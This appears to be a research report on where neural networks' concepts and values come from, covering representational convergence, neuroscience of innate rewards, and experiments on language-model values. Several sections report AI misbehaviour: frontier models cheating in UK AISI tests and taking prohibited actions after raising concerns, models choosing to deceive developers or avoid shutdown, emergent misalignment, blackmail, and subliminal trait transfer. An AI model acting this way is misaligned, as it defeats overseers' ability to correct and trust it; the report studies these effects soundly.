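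The two studies may disagree about neighbour overlap because they measured different things. Usama and Chang used the activity at the last token of a reasoning problem, while Cárdenas Piepereit averaged the activity over the tokens of a small set of words. Usama and Chang's score for trained models also varies with the analysis, since the same models had an average CKA of 0.83 to 0.90 when the problems were grouped by difficulty. It is therefore uncertain whether training makes language models less alike. But untrained models can reach a CKA above 0.8, so a high CKA between trained transformers does not by itself show that they learned the same things.

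### From convergence to "architecture does not matter"

The argument that architecture does not matter has several steps:

1. Capable networks with different architectures have similar representations.
2. The architectures in these comparisons are diverse enough to stand for others that people might build.
3. The similarity comes from the structure of the world and would survive a change of training data.
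4. Networks with similar representations have the same concepts.
5. Therefore any capable network will have much the same concepts, whatever its architecture.

The evidence suggests that different networks converge only partly on the same concepts. Capable vision models share some dimensions, mostly ones for broad categories, and language models share part of this structure. But each network also has many dimensions that others lack.

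These studies cover a narrow range of architectures. Convolutional networks and transformers made up 93% of Mahner and colleagues' models, and all the trained ones learned by small adjustments to the weights of a layered network. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that perform like people, and that designs succeed partly because they suit existing computer chips. Both could make the networks that people build converge even if very different ones are possible. These comparisons also leave out designs that learn badly, such as Teney and colleagues' network without a simplicity bias. There are also signs of differences among the usual architectures. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found convergence among networks that predict how an environment changes, but also constraints associated with their architecture.

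Similar training data could explain much of the agreement. Mahner and colleagues compared seven models with the same architecture and objective but different datasets, and found that their universality varied less than that of seven models chosen at random. But all seven datasets were huge collections of captioned pictures from the internet. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues that identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similar representations. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that models agree more about common words than rare ones. Disagreement fell as a word's frequency rose, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the frequency, as one would expect if each network estimates the same thing from a limited number of examples.

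If the training data explain why networks agree, architecture may still matter little for networks trained on the same data. But that conclusion would not extend to networks trained on different data, or to cases the data don't settle, such as the red square. Most of these comparisons use everyday photographs, captions and words, the inputs least likely to reveal differences in inductive bias.

Similar geometry is also weaker evidence of shared concepts than it appears. Neighbour overlap and CKA, like the measures of similarity to the brain, do not show how later stages use the activity, so they could not distinguish the two horse detectors that fired identically but served different purposes.

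Networks can also compute the same outputs with different internal geometry. If one unit's activity doubles and the weights that read from it halve, the output stays the same, but the distances between the network's representations of different inputs change. Shi and colleagues showed that this happens in a simple network that compresses and then reconstructs its input. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of runs matched in distances or neighbours, however much data they had. With a penalty on large weights, or with small starting weights, they matched reliably once they had enough data. The architecture and task were the same throughout, so the training procedure and initialisation determined whether the representations matched.

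Researchers can test more directly whether two networks use the same features by connecting them. In model stitching, they run an input through the first layers of one network, translate the resulting activity with a simple learned map, and feed it into the last layers of another network. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi in which this worked for convolutional networks trained on different sets of photographs, though early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Successful stitching is better evidence of shared features than a similarity score, because the second network has to use what it receives.

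Tests on language models give weaker evidence of convergence. Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one model's activity to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. Usama and Chang conclude that models share information without using it, but such a weak classifier may have missed the information the models do use.

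Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate activity from one language model into another. For three pairs of models that read text from left to right, the translations picked out the right question from 20 options in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. For FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, the translations did no better than guessing. FLAN-T5 also had different training data and a different objective, so reading direction may not explain the failure.

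The harder test was to insert the translated activity into the second model while it was writing and see whether its text moved towards the original question. For one pair of models, this worked in 23% of 30 trials, and in none when the inserted activity came from a different question. It never worked for the two pairs in which Mistral-7B received the activity, even though the translations into Mistral-7B had been as accurate as the others.

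## How brains come to hold values

Two brains can hold the same concept but attach different values to it. For example, someone who loves dogs and someone who is terrified of them both have the concept of a dog. Genes could plausibly make people like sweet food because the tongue detects sweetness directly. It is harder to see how genes could make anyone care about a friend's career, because a newborn has no concept of a career.

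### Can genes attach value to a learned concept?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that they cannot do so directly. He starts from an engineering problem. Suppose we want an AI system to value trees, and we expect it to learn a concept of a tree much like ours. Before training, we can't write a program that counts the trees the system believes in, because we don't know which of its units will represent trees or how. Turner thinks evolution faced the same problem:

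1. People learn concepts such as death, family and cheating after birth.
2. The location of each concept in the brain, and the pattern of activity that encodes it, depend on what the person experiences, so genes cannot specify them in advance.
3. A circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening would need that information.
4. Genes therefore cannot build such a circuit, and have to influence values through signals whose location they can specify.

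For example, the nerve cells that carry signals from the eyes sit in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a simple detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. Turner thinks genes cannot do the same for thoughts about seeking power, betraying a partner or meeting someone of higher status. He first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people. For the wider claim that genes can access several interesting mental events, he later raised his estimate to 8% and then lowered it to 3%.

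Behaviour genetics seems to contradict him, an objection made in the essay *The heritability of human values*. Twin studies find that political attitudes, for example, are partly heritable. But genes can affect an attitude without encoding it, for instance by making someone more sensitive to threats or quicker to learn. A reply to the essay estimates that the brain's innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to describe, and an adult's desires millions or billions. It also notes that people have about 25,000 genes but some 100 trillion connections between neurons. These numbers make it unlikely that genes specify our desires one by one, but genes could still specify many innate detectors.

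### What a fixed location would provide

Turner's second step requires that learned concepts don't always end up in the same place. He argues that they don't, because people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit that checked the usual place for thoughts about people would therefore miss those thoughts in a blind person, yet blind people care about others.

Evidence from reading weakens this answer, because the visual word form area is in a predictable place in the brain and responds to Braille even in blind people.

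But knowing where a region is does not give access to what it represents. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. Suppose genes connected a reward circuit to the whole word form area. The region's total activity would show roughly that the person was looking at text, so the circuit could make reading pleasant, but it could not make love letters more pleasant than parking fines, because that depends on which words the person is reading and what they mean.

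A connection to particular neurons would not solve the problem, because their code depends on learning. Even networks that differ only in their starting weights can develop mostly different dimensions. The code can also change within one brain. A comment on *Symbol Grounding and Human Social Instincts*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, points out that anything reading a learned representation has to keep relearning it or gradually lose accuracy.

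Researchers used untrained monkeys' brain activity to separate English words from nonsense, but they needed the correct answers to do it. The brain could learn to read its own concepts in the same way if genes can supply something like correct answers, and Byrnes proposes that it learns this way.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

In *Two Subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a **learning subsystem** and a **steering subsystem**. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its large-scale wiring and learning rules are innate, but its adjustable connections start out random, so at birth its outputs are useless.

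The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains innate instructions, such as to get goosebumps when cold, and it sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. Byrnes thinks these instructions and signals are the main reason people pursue status and squirrels bury nuts, even though their cortices learn in roughly similar ways.

The steering subsystem has its own crude senses. Mice run when a dark shape expands in the upper part of their visual field, because it is often a bird of prey. The visual cortex may learn to recognise the same shape, but genes can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. Byrnes therefore expects the innate reaction to use a separate visual system in the brainstem, the superior colliculus. Such detectors make mistakes. One that evolved to detect venomous spiders may also respond to a centipede and miss a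 spider that sits still.

Learned predictors connect the two subsystems. Each predictor receives many signals from the cortex and learns to predict one innate reaction, using the reaction as the correct answer. If a spider makes someone's heart race, a predictor learns which patterns in the cortex were active at the time. Those patterns can later set off the same reaction when the person only hears that there is a spider behind the chair.

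*Symbol Grounding and Human Social Instincts* applies this to goslings, which follow whatever suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector registers something mother-like during those hours and trains a predictor on its appearance. The predictor then stops learning, and the gosling follows whatever matches, which is usually its mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes considers this mechanism plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the imprinting literature to know whether it is correct.

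Some of Turner's critics argue that cases like this show evolution solving the problem he describes. Turner replies that imprinting relies on things the animal can see, and asks what simple cue could stand in for "this person is cheating me". Another critic points out that circuits for hunger, danger and mating evolved long before the cortex, so genes could specify goals as states of the body and leave the cortex to learn what causes them. Turner agrees that he should have discussed this, but doubts that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

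Much of this dispute is about what "directly" means. If Byrnes is right, genes never locate the concept of a spider, but they supply the signal that lets a predictor locate it.

### How a friend could acquire worth

Suppose a child often meets a girl called Zoe in a park. Zoe's smile triggers an innate warm reaction. We can score the reaction as 1 and its absence as 0. A predictor receives two signals from the child's cortex, one for Zoe and one for the park, and adds their weights to predict the reaction. After each event, it changes the weight of every active signal by half the prediction error.

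| Event | Prediction | Actual reaction | New weights (Zoe, park) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoe in the park | 0 | 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Park without Zoe | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| Zoe in the park | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63, 0.38 |
| Park without Zoe | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63, 0.19 |

With more visits, the weights approach 1 for Zoe and 0 for the park. The predictor has learned to rely on the signal for Zoe, although nothing in the child's genes specified which input that would be.

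At home, thinking about Zoe activates the same signal, so it produces some of the same warmth. But Zoe isn't there to smile, so if the predictor kept learning, each daydream would lower the weight it gives her. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that these predictors learn only while the person is attending to the relevant senses, so imagining something uses a prediction without changing it.

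So far the child values Zoe's company, which is different from caring how Zoe feels. Byrnes explains the second kind of value with what he calls a compassion/spite circuit. In simplified form, the reward it produces is

reward = *a* × *f* × *q*

Here *q* is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is how much seems to be at stake. If Zoe looks miserable, *q* is negative, so the child feels bad if Zoe is a friend and good if she is an enemy. In both cases the child knows the same thing about Zoe's feelings.

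The circuit needs a way to obtain each of these quantities:

- For *q*, it uses a predictor that has learned which patterns in the cortex accompany the child's own displeasure. When innate detectors register a face or voice, attention briefly leaves the child's own bodily sensations. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is probably Zoe's, so the predictor reports her displeasure instead of the child's.
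- For *f*, one influence may be whether Zoe is around when things go well, for example because she shares her food when the child is hungry. *Social Drives 2*, a later post by Byrnes, suggests that the setting moves towards "enemy" when someone makes life worse, as when a sister insists on sushi and the family can order only one meal.
- For *a*, it uses the jump in alertness when the child notices who the person is.

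Through reinforcement, thoughts and plans that lead to Zoe being happy then become attractive in themselves. But the same reward can also reinforce other responses. In *Social Drives 1* (2025), Byrnes notes that if a friend's suffering is unpleasant, people can escape the feeling by helping, by looking away, or by persuading themselves that the friend is fine or deserves it. So an innate reward for sympathy does not determine whether a person grows up kind.

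### How much of this account has support?

Byrnes says he is very confident about the two subsystems (innate detectors and predictors), but he calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best". A 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents these circuits as a sketch.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* collects evidence for the general picture. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the area where they learn associations. An innate training signal can also depend on something learned. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely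 a note matches a song the bird has memorised from an older bird.

In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published a computer model showing that a crude cue can be enough to teach a more complex concept. The model started with a detector for one object making another move, and labelled the likely mover as a hand. It also had an innate face detector, and learned to tell where people were looking on the assumption that people tend to look towards hands.

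Direct evidence for the compassion circuit is much weaker. In a 2014 experiment, rats freed a trapped rat only when they were on friendly terms with it. Byrnes concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain this behavior, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak.

### Reinforced thoughts and inherited concepts

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, also combines hardwired rewards with a cortex that starts out random. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, describes how a friend's smiles could lead to a value. Each smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "friendship shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations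 like those where it formed.

Shard theory explains in more detail than Byrnes's account how rewards become habits of choosing, but in less detail how an innate circuit could respond to a learned concept. It also uses "value" more broadly than this report has so far, where the word means a stable preference. In its standard example, a baby learns to reach for a juice pouch, and what the baby has learned may influence its choices only when juice is nearby.

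*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024) compares shard theory with psychology and finds it incomplete. People can learn to want something without having a concept of it. Conscious plans can also override a learned craving, although addiction and failed diets show that they often don't. The essay adds that the concepts in our long-term plans probably come less from our own rewards than from what other people tell us or do.

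Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI, proposes that human values are mostly concepts that the cortex learns by predicting what people say and do, much as a language model learns from text. Hunger and pain strongly direct behaviour, but once someone has food and shelter, innate rewards give little guidance. People then rely on cultural norms. Praise and blame attach worth to these concepts, and the worth spreads to other concepts that people mention alongside them. Millidge thinks this is why people adopt bundles of logically unrelated political opinions.

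Millidge calls his account speculative and expects many details to be wrong. It explains why people can change their values after a conversation or a book, which would be odd if values were a direct readout of innate drives. It probably gives words too large a role, since infants become attached to their parents before they can speak. Innate drives and culture can also work together. Two children may have the same innate desire for admiration, but if one grows up where people admire hospitality and the other where they admire thrift, that desire will lead them to value different things.

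### A human with a dog's brain

According to some accounts of shard theory, a person's values depend heavily on the order of their experiences and hardly at all on the structure of their brain. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* objects that a dog with the same experiences as a person would probably develop quite different values. Without the right circuits, a creature with a human body and a dog's brain might never learn to speak, let alone value a good argument, even if it lived an ordinary human life.

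Defenders of shard theory accept this and give two reasons. A dog's brain would produce different rewards, for example for the smell and taste of food. It would also have different abilities, and therefore different experiences. A creature that never learns to read will not come to value reading. These defenders argue that architecture has little further influence once rewards and abilities are held constant. Deafness, for instance, should affect someone's values in the same way whether the cause is in the ear or the brain.

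This reply makes the original claim much narrower, because a brain's structure determines many of its abilities and all its innate rewards. The narrower claim is also doubtful, since changing only the architecture in the red-square example changed how the network treated a new case. Two brains with equal abilities and identical rewards could likewise draw different lessons from the same childhood. If adults smile at two children whenever they tell the truth politely, one may come to value honesty and the other good manners.

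### Are moral rules innate?

Philosophers and psychologists have a related dispute about morality. The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that people are born with something like a moral grammar for analysing acts by their causes, intentions and side effects. His evidence includes the fact that most people accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but reject pushing someone in front of it to save the same five. They find it hard to state a principle that separates the cases, and few parents teach one.

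The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposes a looser kind of nativism, in which evolution prepared people to develop concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and each culture then modifies them. Care, for example, evolved as a response to signs of distress in one's own child, but can now extend to baby seals and cartoon characters.

If Turner is right, Mikhail's theory has a gap. A rule against intentional killing depends on the concepts of intention and killing, and genes can't simply connect the rule to concepts that a child has yet to learn. Mikhail could reply that these concepts are partly innate, but he would then have to reject the idea that the cortex learns its contents from scratch. Haidt's theory fits Byrnes's account more easily, because a crude detector for signs of distress could train predictors that later respond to seals.

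The philosopher Jesse Prinz denies that people need any innate morality. He argues that children acquire moral values when adults train general emotions, such as anger, disgust and guilt, towards whatever their culture condemns, which would explain why moral codes vary so much. Another philosopher, Shaun Nichols, has tried to show how children could learn subtle rules from little evidence. Suppose a child is deciding between two rules:

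- Do not cause harm.
- Do not cause harm or allow it to happen.

A child who hears only about wrongful acts, such as hitting or stealing, can learn a rule that forbids doing harm rather than a wider rule that also forbids allowing it. If half of the cases that the wider rule forbids are acts, each example is twice as probable under the narrower rule, so ten examples multiply the odds in favour of the narrower rule by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The child can therefore learn to distinguish doing harm from allowing it without being taught the distinction or having an innate rule. The calculation assumes that the child already considers both rules and can recognise an act, so it reduces what must be innate but does not explain where the candidate rules come from.

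Experiments with infants support nativism less strongly than they once seemed to. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character struggling up a hill, another that helped it and a third that pushed it down. When offered the helper and the hinderer, 26 of 28 infants aged six or ten months reached for the helper. In 2025, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported a much larger replication attempt by 37 laboratories, with 567 infants in the analysis. Of the infants who saw the helping and hindering, 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

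The replication is strong evidence against a reliable preference for helpers in this task between about five and ten months old. It doesn't refute Haidt or Byrnes. Both expect innate reactions to need experience before they apply to new cases, and perhaps coloured shapes on a hill don't trigger those reactions. Mikhail's main evidence comes from the judgements of older children and adults. But nativists can no longer use the hill experiment to show that moral evaluation appears before much learning.

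### The design of the learner and the source of reward

"Brain architecture" can mean the design of the part that learns, including its size, connections and learning rules. It can also mean the innate circuits that produce rewards. In artificial networks, only the design of the learner is called architecture. The reward circuits are more like the training objective, although in a brain the learner and the reward circuits are both made of neurons and depend on genes.

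The design of a brain's learning system limits what the brain can value, and its rewards influence which of those things it does value. Giving a human a dog's brain would change both the learning system and the rewards, so it could not show which of them matters, but we can imagine changing one at a time. A human cortex with a dog's hypothalamus and brainstem might learn what a reputation is and never care about having one. If a dog's cortex were combined with human reward circuits, the animal might crave approval without being able to form the concept of a reputation.

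The arguments about values therefore support different claims:

- Turner's argument limits what innate rewards can respond to directly. It does not show that rewards are unimportant, or that every learner would form the same values from them.
- Byrnes's comparison of people with squirrels supports the importance of rewards, as does Haidt's theory if his moral concerns begin as innate emotional reactions.
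- Mikhail's theory attributes moral structure to the design of the learner, since a moral grammar is a way of analysing acts and not a reward.
- Shard theory, Millidge, Prinz and Nichols give most weight to experience. Shard theory still relies on innate rewards, Prinz on innate emotions, and Nichols on a learner that can consider suitable rules.

The fixed location of the reading area is evidence that a learner's connections affect where in the brain a skill develops, but not that they affect what people care about.

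People who differ more in their social instincts than in their ability to learn would provide better evidence than comparisons between species. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to understand the world and other people well but lack some of the usual social instincts. If that description is right, a normal capacity to learn moral concepts isn't enough to make someone care about them. However, his evidence comes partly from personal acquaintance, and sociopaths may also differ in how they learn or in how other people treated them as children.

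## Where the values of language models come from

Unlike a child's upbringing, a language model's training can be repeated with different text, so researchers can test directly which factors change the model's values. To do this, they need a way to measure those values. They can ask the model to choose between outcomes or observe what it does in a task, but the two methods do not always give the same result.

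### Asking a model to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and the models had to answer "A" or "B". Because a model's answers vary, the researchers repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one.

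They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that expresses how strongly the model prefers it. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the kayak has an average utility of 0, the fall in poverty has 1, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time.

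Utilities fit a model's choices well only if the choices are consistent. For example, no utilities could describe a model that always preferred a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. In the largest models, the probability of such a cycle was below 1%, and utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities only partly predict answers in other formats.

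Some of the utilities are disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly.

Trivial changes to a question can change a language model's answer, so these preferences might come from the wording. To check this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the questions. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

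The high correlation is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but weaker evidence about close comparisons. The list includes an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth and a gift of $10. Any sensible ranking puts these far apart, which keeps the correlation high even if many closer choices flip. The ratio of American to Japanese lives depends on close choices and on a curve the researchers fitted to the utilities.

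Averaging over the two orders can also hide instability. A model that always picks whichever option comes first chooses each outcome half the time, so it appears indifferent in the fit. The format also doesn't allow the answer "neither", so a very slight leaning can look like a definite preference.

### Watching what a model does

The alternative is to give a model a task in which breaking a rule would help, and see whether it breaks the rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. A second model reads the record of each attempt and flags cheating, but it can miss cases, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

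All five of the leading models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took those actions anyway.

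GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore score better on a questionnaire about rules than its behaviour warrants. This is the difference between knowing a value and having it, which the MASK benchmark measured for honesty. But behaviour is an imperfect measure too, because an agent disposed to obey rules may still break one if it misreads the rule or if another disposition is stronger. The best evidence for a value would be a preference that appears in both questionnaires and behavioural tests.

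### What the pretraining text says about AI

Language models read a great deal about AI during pretraining, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this affects how a model behaves when it takes the role of an AI assistant. They compared four transformers with 6.9 billion weights each, which had trained on about 550 billion tokens. The versions differed only in what their training text contained about AI:

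- One version read ordinary web text.
- For another, a filter removed most text about AI.
- The other two read the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total. In one case the documents described AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other they described systems that behaved well.

The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the system's developers intended, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios, but not to the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

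| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The architecture was the same throughout, so the large differences must come from the training text. The rise from 45% to 51% is less certain because Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. That rise also did not extend to the other scenarios.

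All four models then went through the same post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time. The model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI still did so only 9% of the time.

The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been exposed to more of it. If so, the effect of pretraining text on a model's values depends partly on later training.

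In another comparison, the timing of the documents made only a small difference. After post-training, a model that had read about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. A model that had read such documents only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, chose it 15.2% of the time.

These scenarios have the same weakness as other written choices. A model that has read thousands of stories about honest AI systems may pick the honest option because it has learned how such characters act. This kind of prediction can become an assistant's behaviour, since the model produces the assistant's words by predicting them. But the models were too weak for long tasks with real opportunities to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would persist in those tasks.

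### When post-training changes values

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference optimisation usually follows. People or another model compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred answer more likely.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured which of these stages changes the opinions a model expresses. They started from four pretrained models in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and saved copies throughout post-training. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

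Supervised fine-tuning changed these probabilities quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and had essentially peaked after 9% of the training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes matched the datasets, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, although both datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

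Preference optimisation with two popular datasets usually changed the answers less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, though one method did raise support for action on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style and length and seldom in the values they express. Training on such pairs doesn't shift the model from one value to the other.

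To test this explanation, they made 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. They trained the smallest Llama model to prefer the supportive answers, using three methods on the same data. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer on immigration.

| Method | Change | Feature that Bhatia and colleagues think explains it |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | A penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model |
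| SimPO | +0.15 | Little further change once the preferred answer leads by a set margin |
| DPO | +0.53 | A stronger push towards answers that the fine-tuned model already finds likely |

The starting weights, data and architecture were the same, so this comparison shows that the objective can matter a great deal. But PPO allowed larger changes when its penalty was weaker, so its result also depends on that setting.

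The experiment measured opinions in single answers, and a neutral answer may reflect a cautious style more than a value. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* extends the comparison to behaviour. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. These versions behaved much like the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. They were similar in their choices in moral dilemmas, in their unsafe answers, and in how often they cheated when they had to make a program run faster. This suggests that reinforcement learning added little to these traits, but the comparison does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, and the researchers warn against applying it to other model families.

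*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing fine-tuning examples that display a bad trait often works surprisingly poorly, even though it ought to help if the fine-tuning examples cause the trait. The persistent traits it examines include expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

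### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change values that don't appear in the examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers praised the idea that AI should enslave people. The effect, called emergent misalignment, also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from another developer.

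In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model wrote the same kind of code but did not become misaligned elsewhere, so the code alone did not cause the misalignment. The original examples fit an assistant that is willing to harm its users, and the model seems to have learned that broader disposition instead of the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

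Something similar can happen when a model learns to cheat in ordinary training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Good pretraining text may not prevent this. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

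Emergent misalignment is a case of inductive bias, since "write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit the fine-tuning examples. The pretraining text is a plausible source of the bias, because people who secretly sabotage someone's software are often malicious in other ways. But these experiments used only transformers, so the architecture could also contribute.

### Subliminal learning

The starting weights can determine what a model learns from data that seem to have nothing to do with values. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Their experiment had four steps:

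1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls.
2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers.
3. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.

The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different pretrained models.

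As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose that one internal unit in a base model happens to make both "owl" and "7" more likely. A teacher that favors owls has higher activity in that unit, so it writes slightly more 7s in its number lists. A student that starts with the same weights can learn to write more 7s by raising the activity of that unit, which also makes "owl" more likely. In a different base model, the unit that produces 7s might have no connection to owls, and the same lists would teach the student only about numbers.

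Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Let the student start at weights θ₀, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. For a given input, let *J* be the table that lists how much each output changes when each weight rises slightly. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about *J*Δ. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this step points in the same direction as the teacher's change, multiply the two:

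Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student either towards the teacher's weights or at right angles to that direction. If the student starts from different weights, its table *J* is different and the product can be positive or negative. The theorem covers only a small step towards the teacher's exact outputs, so it doesn't establish how much of the trait a student will pick up after many steps on sampled numbers.

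### How fragile is the effect?

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity. Training on the numbers gave the student a similar pattern. When the researchers reversed the student's change along this pattern, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. Some animals, including raccoons and frogs, had no effective vector, and students did not learn to prefer them.

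Only some of the numbers carry the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found that related traits tend to transfer together.

The effect can depend on details that have little to do with values. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the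 training, but in only 13% when the test left them out.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. The original experiment used two copies of one base model, which have the same architecture, random initial weights and pretraining data, so it couldn't show which of these matters. To find out, Tang and colleagues used families of models that share some of these properties but not others.

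For each pairing, thousands of students trained on a teacher's numbers, with many different settings, while control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain in percentage points among those students. Pythia and OLMo are families of small transformers.

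| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
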